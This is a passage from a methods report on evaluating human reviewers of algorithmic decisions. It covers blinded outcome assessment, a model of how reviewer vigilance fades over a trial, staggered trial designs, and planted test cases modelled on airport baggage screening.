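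The unblinded assessors were too generous to both groups, especially the treated one. They recorded 35 percent fewer failures than the blinded assessors among treated patients and 18 percent fewer among controls. As in the example of the 100 disagreements, a few rulings in the same direction were enough to bias the results. The two kinds of assessor typically agreed on 78 percent of patients, and in the median trial, reclassifying 3 percent of the patients would have removed the bias.

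A year later, the same group reported on 16 trials, with 2,854 patients, that scored outcomes on scales such as ratings of illness severity. Unblinded assessors exaggerated the effect by 0.23 standard deviations (interval 0.06 to 0.40), or 68 percent (interval 14 to 230) of the effect that blinded assessors found. The trial with the largest bias used a scale on which assessors usually agree closely, so training assessors to be consistent does not replace blinding them. For outcomes measured as the time until something happens, *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials* gives a ratio of 0.73 (interval 0.57 to 0.93), again in favour of the treatment.

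### Why a larger study found no average effect

The main evidence on the other side is the MetaBLIND study, *Impact of blinding on estimated treatment effects in randomised clinical trials* (Moustgaard, Clayton and colleagues, 2020). The researchers gathered 142 meta-analyses (studies that pool the results of several trials) containing 1,153 trials, and within each meta-analysis they compared trials that had blinded people with trials that hadn't. For assessors judging subjective outcomes, the average ratio between the two groups' estimated effects was 1.01 (interval 0.86 to 1.18), based on 397 trials. Bias did not clearly increase when outcomes were more subjective. The researchers, who included Hróbjartsson, called the result surprising.

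Both findings can hold because they come from different comparisons. Hróbjartsson and colleagues compared two judgements of the same patients, so little besides the assessors' knowledge could explain a difference. Moustgaard and colleagues compared separate trials, which can differ in other ways. For instance, trials that resemble ordinary care may be less likely to use blinding and may also find smaller benefits, because patients follow the treatment less closely. This could hide the exaggeration by unblinded assessors. Moustgaard and colleagues think that such differences would more often exaggerate the effect of blinding than hide it, but they can't rule out that the effect was hidden. Some trials may also have been put in the wrong group, since publications often describe blinding badly, and such errors pull the ratio towards 1.

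Assessors also differ in ways that an average does not show. Across the 21 trials, the ratio ranged from 0.02 to 14.4, and Hróbjartsson and colleagues suggest that some trials had neutral assessors and others had assessors with strong leanings. Researchers seldom use both blinded and unblinded assessors in the same trial, and they may do so mainly where they expect bias, which would make those trials unusual.

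*The impact of blinding on trial results* (Pitre, Kirsh and colleagues, 2023) brought together both kinds of comparison. The table shows its results for assessors judging yes-or-no outcomes, beside the two earlier estimates.

| Source | What it compares | Trials | Ratio (interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hróbjartsson and colleagues | Two judgements of the same patients | 21 | 0.64 (0.43 to 0.96) |
| Pitre and colleagues | Two judgements within the same trial | 83 | 0.86 (0.81 to 0.92) |
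| Pitre and colleagues | Different trials, least adjusted | 1,579 | 0.82 (0.71 to 0.96) |
| Moustgaard and colleagues | Different trials | 397 | 1.01 (0.86 to 1.18) |

Pitre and colleagues also give an adjusted figure of 1.04 for comparisons between trials, but it is based on a single study of 397 trials, which appears to be MetaBLIND itself. Wang, Parpia and colleagues (2024) later synthesized 41 studies in *Compelling evidence from meta-epidemiological studies demonstrates overestimation of effects in randomized trials*. They put the ratio for subjective outcomes at 0.69 (interval 0.51 to 0.93) and rated the evidence as highly certain.

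Unblinded assessors probably exaggerate effects when the outcome needs judgement, by an amount that varies too much to correct afterwards. Nobody seems to have tested this in human review of algorithmic decisions. The assessor there is often a senior colleague of the reviewers who has an opinion about whether a machine should be doing the work, so strong leanings seem more likely than in an average medical trial.

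Hróbjartsson and colleagues call blinded assessment a minor procedure compared with running a trial, but *Blinded Outcome Assessment Was Infrequently Used and Poorly Reported in Open Trials* found that researchers often skip it.

### A masked assessment, step by step

Masking is another word for blinding. An agency could mask its assessors as follows:

1. Before anyone sees results, the researchers write down what makes a decision right, including what to do when a file supports two answers.
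2. Someone who takes no further part rebuilds each file as it stood at the time of the decision. This person removes names, the reviewer's notes, both decisions, the arm, and any later letter that gives the result away.
3. The same person mixes the disagreements with a random sample of agreed cases and shuffles them.
4. Two assessors separately decide each claim from the beginning. The form asks what the claimant should have received, because asking whether a decision was right would reveal the decision.
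5. Where the two differ, they discuss the case, or a third assessor settles it, with everything still hidden.
6. The assessors guess, for each case, what the reviewer had decided and whether it differed from the algorithm's decision.
7. The researchers match the rulings to the original decisions and count.

Mixing disputed files with agreed ones matters because an assessor who receives only disagreements can often work out the reviewer's answer. If reviewers mostly overturn refusals, a disputed file is probably one the reviewer wanted to approve.

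*Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (2024) describes two experts who followed much of this procedure to check the labels in AI test sets. They worked through the examples in random order, without seeing the original label or the model's answer, then discussed their differences and settled nearly all of them. Of the labels that changed in the discussion, 69 percent changed because an expert had at first overlooked a contradiction in the text. A single assessor would have left those mistakes in place, and assessors of benefit claims could just as easily overlook a contradiction between two documents.

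The researchers need the right benchmark for the assessors' guesses. *Study Protocol*, the plan for a trial of a capsule for slipped discs, compares assessors' correct guesses with 50 percent, which suits a trial with two equal groups. If disagreements make up a third of an agency's mix of files, an assessor who always guesses "no disagreement" will be right 67 percent of the time without any clue. Calculating a blinding index for each kind of case avoids this problem.

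Researchers should also calculate the index for each assessor. *Is blinding in studies of manual soft tissue mobilisation of the back* reported a combined index of −0.01 in a trial of back massage, almost exactly what guessing would produce. But one assessor had answered "I do not know" every time, so the researchers couldn't calculate an index for that person. Another scored 0.27 for the treated group, above the usual limit of 0.2, though this was based on few cases and had a wide margin of error.

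Checking the 296 disagreements and 500 agreed cases from the earlier example twice, at 20 minutes a file, would take about 530 hours. Masking only a small subsample to show that the unmasked assessors are fair would save an agency time, but Hróbjartsson and colleagues advise against it because such a comparison is too small to detect the bias.

### Where masking breaks

Masking is hardest when the reviewer has added evidence to the file. Suppose the algorithm refused a claim and the reviewer phoned the employer, obtained a missing payslip and approved it. If the assessor sees the payslip, its date reveals that someone intervened. If the researchers remove it, the assessor will probably rule that the refusal was right, and the reviewer will get no credit for the most useful part of the work. The assessor can instead rule twice, first on the original file and then with the payslip added. The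 second ruling shows whether the claimant got the right result, and comparing the two shows how much the new evidence contributed. Researchers should report both because the second ruling is not fully masked.

Some medical trials have the same difficulty. Hróbjartsson and colleagues had to exclude trials whose assessors could see the treatment, for example because ceramic material showed up on an X-ray. In a small office, assessors may recognise a colleague's case from the claimant's story. Assessors from another region would recognise fewer cases but may also know less about local rules.

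Committees that confirm outcomes don't remove bias if they start from unblinded assessors' work. Hróbjartsson and colleagues left such committees out of their review because they often know the first assessor's view or receive only the cases in which that assessor recorded an event. A committee that sees only recorded events can reject false ones but can't find those the first assessor missed. Similarly, an appeals panel that looks only at complaints can't find errors that nobody complained about.

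Masking also can't remove a mistake that the assessor and the reviewer share. If the whole agency misreads a rule about part-time work, masked assessors from the agency will confirm the reviewers' misreading and count the algorithm's correct decisions as errors. An assessor trained outside the agency, or a lawyer who checks the written standard before the assessments begin, is a better safeguard against shared mistakes.

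### Outcomes that need less judgement

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by choosing outcomes that depend little on an assessor's opinion. Hróbjartsson and colleagues expected less bias for outcomes such as death, though none of the trials they studied used such an outcome. The ratio was 0.55 for clearly subjective outcomes and 0.93 for moderately subjective ones, but the difference could be due to chance.

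In public administration, the closest equivalent to blinded assessment is to use records kept for other purposes, because the clerk who makes them usually doesn't know about the experiment. A payroll record can show whether a claimant earned more than they declared, and a court record shows whether a released defendant came to the hearing. The hospital admissions that Grimon and Mills used in their child-protection experiment have the same advantage.

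These records have gaps. A payment record shows what the agency paid, which isn't always what it owed, so researchers need to compare it with an outside source such as payroll data. A court record can't show whether a jailed defendant would have come to the hearing if released. Appeals depend on who complains, so they reveal wrongful refusals but rarely wrongful payments. The tribunal also normally reads the original decision, so it isn't masked. An objective outcome can also be too narrow. Payroll data will settle a dispute about earnings, but an assessor, who should be masked, still has to judge whether a claimant had good reason to leave a job.

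## Calculating how far a short trial misstates steady-state review

Masked assessors can establish how many errors reviewers caught during a trial. If scrutiny then fades, that figure is too high for later years, and a simple model shows by how much.

Let t be the number of weeks since the reviewers began working with the system. The model gives the catch rate at time t as:

c(t) = c_s + (c_0 − c_s)·exp(−t/τ)

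The catch rate starts at c_0 and falls toward its steady-state value, c_s. The fading time, τ, is how long the gap between the current rate and c_s takes to shrink to about 37 percent of its original size. The gap shrinks by the same proportion every week, so the catch rate falls quickly at first and then levels off.

Online advertising provides some evidence for this shape. *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) describes ten changes to Google's ad system that altered how willing people were to click on search ads. Each group's willingness moved towards a new level along a roughly exponential curve, at a similar speed in all ten cases. These are averages over large groups of people deciding whether to click on an ad, so they only mildly support using the model for caseworkers.

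### The average over a trial

A trial usually reports one catch rate for its whole length, T. If about the same number of wrong decisions reaches the reviewers each week, that figure is the average of c(t) between 0 and T. The steady-state part doesn't change, so we only need to average the fading part:

(1/T)·∫₀ᵀ exp(−t/τ) dt = (τ/T)·(1 − exp(−T/τ))

Call this F. The trial's catch rate is then:

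Average catch rate = c_s + (c_0 − c_s)·F

F is the share of the original gap that remains in the trial's average. It is close to 1 for a very short trial and approaches 0 as the trial gets longer. Wang and Baiocchi model reviewers one decision at a time, and their formulas contain the same factor as a sum over decisions.

In medical statistics, Kenny, Voldal and colleagues (2021) draw the same distinction in *Analysis of stepped wedge cluster randomized trials*, between a treatment's average effect over a period and its long-term effect. The two are equal if the effect never changes but generally differ otherwise, so researchers have to choose beforehand which to estimate.

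### A six-week trial

Suppose reviewers catch 60 percent of errors at first and settle at 35 percent, with a fading time of 8 weeks, and the trial lasts 6 weeks. These values are illustrative, since nobody has measured them for people who review automated decisions.

T/τ is 0.75, and exp(−0.75) is 0.472. F is therefore (8/6) × 0.528 = 0.704, and the trial measures:

0.35 + 0.25 × 0.704 = 0.526

In the agency with 10,000 decisions and 400 errors a year, the trial results imply that reviewers will catch 210 errors annually. At the steady state they catch 140, so the projection is 50 percent too high. By the end of the sixth week, their catch rate has already dropped to 47 percent.

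If observation also raises the catch rate by 5 points for as long as the trial runs, the trial measures a rate of 0.576, which projects to 230 errors caught. That projection is 90 too high, 70 because of fading and 20 because of observation.

A constant 5 points is a simplification, because the size of such effects is uncertain and they may take time to build up. Berkhout and colleagues cite hand-hygiene research in which staff changed their behaviour about 14 minutes after an observer appeared, and changed it further after 50 minutes.

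At a wrong-override rate of 1 percent, reviewers add 96 errors a year. Without the observation effect, the trial projects a net gain of 114, while the steady-state net gain is 44. The overstatement is still 70 errors, but it is now much larger than the real gain. With the observation effect, the trial projects a net gain of 134, about three times the true figure.

Reviewers who scrutinise less may also overturn fewer correct decisions. If the wrong-override rate, w, halves to 0.5 percent, they overturn only 48 correct decisions, and the steady-state net gain is 92. Requests for changes halved among the code reviewers Yu and colleagues studied, but that count includes both justified and mistaken requests.

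The trial would record part of the fall in w. The table assumes that w falls at the same speed as the catch rate, and its figures are rounded separately.

| Situation | Errors corrected | Correct decisions spoiled | Net errors prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial, w stays at 1% | 210 | 96 | 114 |
| Steady state, w stays at 1% | 140 | 96 | 44 |
| Trial, w falling from 1% to 0.5% | 210 | 82 | 129 |
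| Steady state, w at 0.5% | 140 | 48 | 92 |

Under that assumption, the amount by which the trial overstates the net gain is:

N·F·[e·(c_0 − c_s) − (1 − e)·(w_0 − w_s)]

Here w_0 and w_s are the starting and steady-state wrong-override rates, N is the number of decisions and e is the algorithm's error rate. With 24 correct decisions for every wrong one, the expression turns negative if the wrong-override rate falls by more than 1/24 of the fall in the catch rate, which is about 1 percentage point in this example. Suppose the wrong-override rate falls from 2 to 0.5 percent while the catch rate falls from 60 to 35 percent. Projecting from the trial would give a net gain of 61, but the steady-state gain is 92.

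### Longer trials and slower fading

The table shows the number of errors reviewers would catch each year, as projected from trials with different lengths and fading times. In every case, the steady state is 140 errors a year and there is no observation effect.

| Fading time (τ) | 2-week trial | 6 weeks | 12 weeks | 26 weeks | 52 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 weeks | 219 | 192 | 172 | 155 | 148 |
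| 8 weeks | 228 | 210 | 192 | 170 | 155 |
| 26 weeks | 236 | 229 | 220 | 203 | 183 |

Only the ratio of T to τ matters, so a 12-week trial of reviewers with an 8-week fading time is as misleading as a 6-week trial of reviewers with a 4-week fading time. If fading takes many months, even a half-year trial mostly measures the early period. The last column shows what the agency would get in its first year, before the reviewers have settled.

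The average catch rate over the whole trial approaches the steady state much more slowly than the reviewers do, because it always includes the early weeks. With an 8-week fading time, the reviewers are within 10 percent of their steady-state catch rate after about 16 weeks, but the average takes about 57 weeks to get that close. Online companies face the same problem when they track a running average of an experiment's effect. Sadeghi, Gupta and colleagues (2021) do this with experiments at Microsoft in *Novelty and Primacy*, and they say a running average can't show the long-term effect if the trend is still moving when the experiment ends.

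Researchers can discard the early weeks, which trial statisticians call a washout period. In the six-week example, using only the last two weeks lowers the projection from 210 errors to 194, but this leaves most of the overstatement and discards two-thirds of the data.

A longer trial also can't remove an observation effect that lasts as long as the trial. After 52 weeks with an 8-week fading time, fading adds 15 errors to the projection and the 5-point observation effect still adds 20.

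Nor does length solve the treatment-exposure problem, in which reviewers who get help on only some cases rely on it less than they would with help on every case. Suppose the algorithm is right 96 percent of the time, full exposure would raise agreement with it by 20 percentage points, and the trial gives help on half the cases. According to a formula by Wang and Baiocchi, even a very long trial will understate the benefit of help by:

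(1 − 0.5) × (2 × 0.96 − 1) × 0.20 = 0.092

That is about 9 percentage points of accuracy.

### Reviewers who improve with practice

The same equations work when reviewers improve and c_0 is lower than c_s. If the example is reversed, so that reviewers start at 35 percent and settle at 60 percent, the trial measures 42.4 percent. That projects to 170 errors caught a year, although the reviewers will eventually catch 240.

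Suppose the reviewers' wrong-override rate also falls from 2 to 1 percent over the same period. Based on the trial, the agency would project a net reduction of only 6 errors a year and might well conclude that review isn't worth paying for. The steady-state reduction would be 144 errors a year.

When the response to a new feature grows over time, Sadeghi and colleagues call this a primacy effect, the opposite of a novelty effect. Wang and Baiocchi describe a "burn-in" period in which algorithmic help makes decisions worse before it becomes useful. They suggest using realistic training to get reviewers through this period before they handle actual cases. Training would also make a short trial more accurate, because reviewers would begin it closer to their steady state.

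Learning and fading can happen together, in which case the catch rate may look stable when it isn't. Consider this example, in which reviewers learn quickly and lose vigilance slowly:

c(t) = 0.35 + 0.35·exp(−t/20) − 0.15·exp(−t/3)

The reviewers catch 55 percent of errors at the start, and 59, 60 and 59 percent at the end of weeks 2, 4 and 6. The rate would then fall to 45 percent after half a year and eventually to 35 percent, although researchers would reasonably think from the first six weeks that it had settled.

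### More cases in the same six weeks

A trial can be wrong because it has too few cases or because it measures the wrong period. Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, warns in its handbook against confusing bias (systematic error) with imprecision. A confidence interval describes only imprecision, meaning how much the result might vary by chance if researchers repeated the same trial with the same new reviewers over the same six weeks.

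In six weeks the agency makes about 1,150 decisions, of which about 46 are wrong. The measured catch rate of 53 percent has a 95 percent interval of about 38 to 67 percent. With ten times as many reviewers and cases, the interval would shrink to between 48 and 57 percent. Neither interval includes the steady-state rate of 35 percent, and the narrower one is more misleading because it makes a wrong estimate look more certain.

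We can combine the two problems by squaring the bias and the standard error, adding them and taking the square root. The result is the typical distance between the trial's figure and the steady state:

| Trial | Decisions | Bias (points) | Standard error (points) | Typical distance (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 weeks, normal caseload | 1,150 | 17.6 | 7.4 | 19.1 |
| 6 weeks, ten times the caseload | 11,500 | 17.6 | 2.3 | 17.7 |
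| 26 weeks, normal caseload | 5,000 | 7.4 | 3.5 | 8.2 |

Collecting ten times as much data in the short trial hardly improves its accuracy. The half-year trial is much more accurate than this enlarged trial, with fewer than half as many decisions.

The exception is when scrutiny fades with the number of cases a reviewer has seen instead of the number of weeks. Giving each reviewer more cases would then speed up the fading and bring the average closer to the steady state. Hiring more reviewers would not help, because each would start as a newcomer. A much heavier caseload could also change how carefully people work, which would introduce a different distortion.

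### Forecasting the steady state from six weeks of data

Six weeks is too short for researchers to find the steady state by fitting the curve to weekly results and reading off where it levels out. The table compares the original curve with one that has a fading time of 15 weeks and a steady state of 20 percent.

| Time | τ = 8 weeks, steady state 35% | τ = 15 weeks, steady state 20% |
|---|---|---|
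| Start | 60.0% | 60.0% |
| 3 weeks | 52.2% | 52.7% |
| 6 weeks | 46.8% | 46.8% |
| Average over 6 weeks | 52.6% | 53.0% |

No realistic trial could distinguish these two steady states. But with a wrong-override rate of 1 percent, review prevents a net 44 errors a year at one and adds a net 16 at the other.

The result also depends on assuming an exponential curve. In *Automatic Detection and Diagnosis of Biased Online Experiments*, Chen, Liu and Xu (2018) found from thousands of LinkedIn experiments that some effects drop sharply and then flatten, while others decline gradually. They fitted the gradual declines with a term proportional to 1/t^0.35, with t in days. If an effect kept following that term, 13 percent of its day-one size would remain after a year, while an exponential with an 8-week fading time would leave almost nothing.

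Companies with many past experiments can avoid choosing a curve. Hartog, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Many Hands Make Light Work*, used the first 20 days of experiments at the delivery company DoorDash to predict their effects on day 55. Their method searches 196 finished experiments for ones that started in a similar way and uses those to estimate how early effects relate to later ones. An agency that has run only one or two trials can't do this, so it has to assume a curve and should report how much the answer changes under other curves.

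For experiments that compare reviewers with and without algorithmic help, *Minimax designs for causal effects in temporal experiments with treatment habituation* (2019) recommends projecting only the habituation effect forwards, after checking that the immediate effect of first-time help stays the same throughout the trial. This helps researchers avoid mistaking a change in the cases or the office for a change in how people respond to the algorithm, but the projection still depends on the assumed habituation curve.

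### One curve, two causes

Even a perfectly measured curve would not show whether a falling catch rate comes from novelty or from observation. Suppose novelty adds 15 points at the start and observation adds 10, and both fade over 8 weeks:

0.35 + 0.15·exp(−t/8) + 0.10·exp(−t/8) = 0.35 + 0.25·exp(−t/8)

This is the original curve. Any other split of the 25 points gives the same curve, so no amount of data from the trial can identify the right split. If the two effects faded at different speeds, the combined curve would have a slightly different shape. But the agency's reviewers see fewer than eight wrong decisions a week, so each weekly catch rate has a margin of error of about 35 points.

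The effect of observation may also not fade during the trial. *Hawthorne Effect with Transient Behavioral and Biochemical Changes* describes an experiment in which households stopped saving electricity once the postcards about the study ended. If reviewers respond like that, a catch rate that levels off at 40 percent may be the true steady state, or it may be a steady state of 35 percent plus 5 points due to observation. The difference is 20 errors a year, and running the trial longer wouldn't show which is correct.

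Other causes can produce the same shape. Chen and colleagues note that their method for detecting novelty can't distinguish it from anything else with the same trend, such as a difference between weekends and weekdays in an experiment that starts on a Saturday. Sadeghi and colleagues describe a test on Microsoft's msn.com page that replaced a button for Outlook.com with one for the Mail app. Clicks rose by 28 percent and then dropped quickly from day to day. The researchers believe people were clicking out of confusion, because the button no longer did what they expected.

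The cause matters because the effects of novelty and observation may follow different schedules. Novelty depends on how long each reviewer has used the system, while observation depends on when the researchers arrive and leave. The schedules match when every reviewer starts on the first day of the trial. A similar problem arises in stepped-wedge trials, in which groups switch to a treatment at different times. Lee (2024), in *Analysis of Stepped-Wedge Cluster Randomized Trials when treatment effects vary*, shows that an analysis that confuses time since a group began treatment with calendar time can get the direction of the effect wrong.

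An agency whose reviewers have used a system for three years should expect little novelty effect in a new trial, but the reviewers may still react to being observed. Novelty will return if the agency hires new reviewers. If reviewers stay one year on average and are equally likely to leave at any time, the 25-point novelty effect would keep the office's long-run catch rate at about 38 percent instead of 35, or 153 errors a year instead of 140. An observation effect would add nothing to the catch rate once the researchers had left. To separate the two effects, researchers have to vary reviewers' experience and their awareness of the study independently, for example by staggering start dates and measuring some of the work covertly.

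## Study designs that reveal the steady state

Separating novelty from observation takes more time and more reviewers than an ordinary six-week trial.

### Staggered starts and withdrawals

Wang and Baiocchi recommend randomising each reviewer's whole schedule of algorithmic help. Some reviewers always have help, some never do, some gain it at a randomly chosen time, and some lose it at a randomly chosen time. Wang and Baiocchi call this a stepped double wedge design because it adds staggered withdrawals to the staggered starts of an ordinary stepped-wedge trial.

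The withdrawals make it possible to measure what Wang and Baiocchi call the skilling effect. This is the difference between reviewers who have just lost the algorithm after always having it and reviewers who never had it. A negative skilling effect means that reviewers have become worse at working alone. Suppose an agency finds these results in the sixth month:

| Group | Decisions correct |
|---|---|
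| Never had help | 80% |
| Got help for the first time this month | 86% |
| Had help from the start | 84% |
| Lost help this month after five months with it | 77% |

The immediate effect of help is 6 points, but habituation has reduced it by 2, so the effect of constant help compared with none is 4 points. The skilling effect is −3 points, and a trial that randomised cases among these experienced users would include that loss in its estimate of the tool's benefit.

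The design assumes that reviewers don't influence one another, that the algorithm stays the same, and that nobody changes behaviour in anticipation of a switch. A reviewer who knows that the algorithm's help will end in March may start practising in February, so researchers should not tell reviewers their schedules. Where colleagues share an office, Wang and Baiocchi suggest randomising whole sites, which requires many sites.

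They also calculate how many reviewers to put on each schedule to keep the worst-case error small. For 100 reviewers and five time steps, their formula gives about 15 who never have help, 12 who always do, 42 spread over four start dates and 30 over four withdrawal dates. By the last step, only the 27 reviewers on constant schedules can show how constant help compares with none. A year of monthly steps has 24 schedules, so it needs at least 24 reviewers.

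Wang and Baiocchi ran simulations comparing this design with the simpler approach of randomising which cases come with help. Randomising cases gives a less noisy estimate but has the treatment-exposure bias described earlier. When simulated reviewers came to agree with the algorithm more as they used it, the stepped design was more accurate overall only in large trials. To be more accurate, it needed about 3,700 reviewers if full exposure raised agreement by 5 percentage points, 830 if by 10, and 175 if by 20.

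The median trial in the review had 89 decision-makers. The simulated reviewers made one decision at each step, so an agency whose reviewers make dozens a week could manage with fewer reviewers. Even so, a small agency that only wants to know the overall benefit of help will usually do better to randomise cases, unless exposure changes its reviewers a great deal. An agency would stagger the rollout to see how reviewers change, which randomising cases can't show without strong assumptions. Only two of the 274 trials in the review used a stepped wedge of any kind.

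An agency that compares human review with automation alone can stagger the dates on which reviewers start. On any given day, it can then compare the catch rate of reviewers who started that week with that of reviewers who started six months earlier. Both groups see the same mix of errors and are equally aware that researchers are watching, so any difference should come from experience.

### Estimators from online experiments

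Online companies have several ways to estimate how users' response to a new feature changes over time. Hohnhold and colleagues at Google used a "post-period". After one group has had the new version for months and another the old one, both groups get the same version. Any remaining difference must come from their earlier experience, but researchers can measure it only at the end.

To track the change, they also gave the new version to a different random set of users each day, drawn from a large pool that normally saw the old one, and compared these newcomers with people who had used the new version throughout. An office of 30 reviewers would run out of newcomers in a month, even if it used only one a day.

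Sadeghi and colleagues at Microsoft instead use difference-in-differences, which needs only the two groups of an ordinary experiment. If T is the average result with the new version and C the average without it, the estimated change in the effect between period 1 and period t is:

(T at t − T at 1) − (C at t − C at 1)

The paper's formulas imply that, with 14 groups and a correlation of 0.5 between the same user's results in different periods, difference-in-differences needs a seventh as many users for the same precision as a staggered design, which switches one group after another to the new version. In a simulation with a true decay rate of 0.333 a day, difference-in-differences gave an estimate of 0.339, with a standard error of 0.052. The staggered design gave 0.581, with a standard error of 2.107, which is too large for the estimate to be useful.

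Difference-in-differences attributes every change in the effect to reviewers' experience. If a new law in the fourth month brings claims that the algorithm handles badly, the benefit of the algorithm's help will shrink for all reviewers, and this will look like habituation. Comparing newcomers with experienced reviewers on the same day avoids this mistake.

In *Efficient Multi-Cohort Inference for Long-Term Effects and Lifetime Value in A/B Testing*, Simionato, Tonon and colleagues (2026) compare every group of newcomers with every earlier group and give more weight to the more precise comparisons. They tested the methods in 100 simulations using clicks from 41,768 users.

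| Method | Width of 95% interval for the change over time | Average error in the long-term effect |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomers against first users | 0.76 | 0.15 |
| Difference-in-differences | 1.08 | 0.16 |
| All groups combined | 0.38 | 0.13 |

Difference-in-differences did worst here because users joined throughout the experiment and the method excluded everyone who joined late. Combining the groups halved the width of the interval but barely improved the long-term forecast, which still depended on extending a fitted curve. The simulated effects decayed exponentially, as all three forecasts assumed, so forecasts of real effects would probably be worse.

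Difference-in-differences also doesn't suit a comparison with automation alone. The automated arm has no reviewers, so its catch rate is always zero, and the formula just compares the reviewers' later catch rate with their earlier one. An agency making this comparison needs staggered starts.

*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports the views of 26 specialists from 15 online platforms and 4 universities. Most agreed that novelty effects are common but that an effect seldom changes from positive to negative. In 200 Netflix experiments that the paper cites, the decision at two weeks would have matched the decision at two months 95 percent of the time.

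This is less reassuring for human review, where a modest change in the catch rate can turn a positive net value negative, as in the earlier example with two indistinguishable curves. The specialists also concluded that nothing replaces a well-run long experiment.

### Run-in periods and routine logs

A run-in period is a washout period planned from the start, so the trial still collects its full length of data afterwards. One platform in the report by Sigerson and colleagues ignores the first few days of data to avoid novelty effects. Reviewers may need a much longer run-in. The table uses the earlier example, in which the catch rate falls from 60 to 35 percent with a fading time of eight weeks. Each run-in is followed by six weeks of measurement.

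| Run-in | Projected errors caught a year |
|---|---|
| None | 210 |
| 8 weeks | 166 |
| 16 weeks | 150 |
| 26 weeks | 143 |
| Steady state | 140 |

Researchers have to guess how long the run-in should be. If the fading time is really 26 weeks, a 16-week run-in still leaves a projection of 188. Researchers should not announce when the run-in ends, since this could make reviewers careful again. They should publish the run-in results, which show how fast behaviour was changing.

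An agency can follow reviewers for years at little cost by using its routine logs, which can show who changed which decision, how long each case was open and when each reviewer started. Reviewers' work has usually been logged since their first day. If the logging is permanent, any extra care it causes is part of the steady state and doesn't distort the estimate.

Logs don't record which decisions were right. To measure the catch rate within about 10 percentage points each quarter, an agency with 10,000 decisions a year would need to find roughly 100 errors, which means checking all of that quarter's 2,500 decisions. Two masked assessors, each spending 20 minutes a file, would need about 1,700 hours in total every quarter, or about a year's work for one person. Results from a long follow-up also reflect changes in staff, rules and the algorithm, so it works best alongside staggered start dates.

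### Randomising what reviewers are told

To measure the observation effect, researchers can check everyone's decisions in the same way but tell only a random half of the reviewers that a check is under way. The medical journal that told some of its peer reviewers about a study did this. Combined with staggered starts, the announcement separates observation from novelty. In the earlier example, where novelty added 15 points to the catch rate and observation added 10, four groups reveal the split that the trial's curve could not:

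| Reviewers | Told about the check | Not told |
|---|---|---|
| New to the system | 60% | 50% |
| Experienced | 45% | 35% |

The difference between the columns is the observation effect, and the difference between the rows is the novelty effect. The design assumes that reviewers believe the announcement and that those who hear it don't tell the others. Researchers also need about 750 wrong decisions, nearly two years' worth for this agency, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between 45 and 35 percent. They need more if reviewers differ a lot in skill.

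### Planted cases and airport baggage screening

Researchers who plant errors in live work already know the right answers, which saves them most of the work of assessment. Airports have done this for decades with threat image projection, which adds a prerecorded X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray of a passenger's bag. A screener who spots the item presses a button, learns that it was fake and inspects the bag again without it. A message also appears when the screener misses a fake item (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005, *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance*).

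The largest published analysis, *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025), used four years of routine logs from a European airport, covering about 1.2 million projected images and 728 screeners. The system put a fake item in 2.9 percent of bags, and the screeners knew that it monitored them.

The airport also ran covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security. Each standard deviation increase in a screener's score on the projected items was associated with about 1.5 times the odds of finding a real one. The projected items therefore helped to identify the better screeners. They were less useful for estimating how many real threats screeners catch, because screeners found a larger share of the projected items than of the real ones, which they found only 79 percent of the time.

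One reason may be that some of the projected images look fake. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, had screeners rate a sample of these images, and according to Buser and colleagues about a third looked unrealistic.

The share of projected items that screeners found also rose over the four years, to around 90 percent. Buser and colleagues could not tell whether the screeners had become more skilled or had learned to recognise the pictures, at least a tenth of which the airport replaced each year. An agency that reuses its planted errors could therefore record a rising catch rate while its reviewers catch fewer real errors.

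The system also gave no usable measure of false alarms, because it counted only the total number of rejected bags, and screeners reject many bags for good reasons, such as large bottles of liquid. An agency that copied the method would learn how often its reviewers catch errors, but it would have to use ordinary decisions to measure how often they wrongly override the algorithm.

Planting cases also changes what reviewers do. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), students searched for letters that appeared on 10 percent of screens. The researchers mixed in 50 extra screens that always contained a target, which raised the overall share to 25 percent. In one experiment, this raised detection on the ordinary screens from 68.7 to 74.4 percent. The gain was 8.4 points for the letter that appeared in most of the planted screens and an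 insignificant 3 points for the other letter.

The benefit appeared even when the students got no feedback on planted screens, which suggests they responded mainly to targets seeming more common. If a benefits agency planted mostly wrong dates of birth, its reviewers might get better at finding those but hardly better at finding miscalculated earnings.

The bell-curve model of the rare-target effect gives a rough estimate of how much difference planted errors make. The table shows the results for the reviewer with a sensitivity of 2 and the agency with 400 real errors among 10,000 decisions.

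| Planted share of all cases | Error rate reviewers face | Catch rate (c) | Wrong-override rate (w) | Net real errors prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.0% | 28% | 0.5% | 65 |
| 1% | 5.0% | 32% | 0.7% | 63 |
| 2.9%, as at the airport | 6.8% | 38% | 1.0% | 51 |

At the airport's rate, reviewers catch 40 more real errors a year but wrongly override 54 more correct decisions. Planting cases only during a trial would again overstate the catch rate, but if the agency planted them permanently, the measured rate would apply to ordinary work. The agency could then decide whether the extra catches are worth the extra wrong overrides, which they may be if a missed error harms a claimant more than a wrong override does.

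Planting fake claims at a rate of 2.9 percent means about 300 a year, or 100 hours of reviewers' time at 20 minutes each. Staff would have to write them, ideally by copying real errors from appeals, and software would have to block any payment or letter the claims triggered. Reviewers who phone claimants or employers are harder to test, because a fake claimant can't answer unless somebody plays the part.

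### Consent, deception and employees' rights

Reviewers may not feel free to refuse a trial run by their employer. If refusing is easy, though, the volunteers may work differently from their colleagues. An agency could also let claimants opt out of a trial that changes who or what decides their claims, as patients can in the aneurysm trial by Shi and colleagues.

With full disclosure, reviewers know which weeks or cases the researchers will check. This is open, but it measures reviewers' best behaviour and gives little evidence of how they work in an ordinary week.

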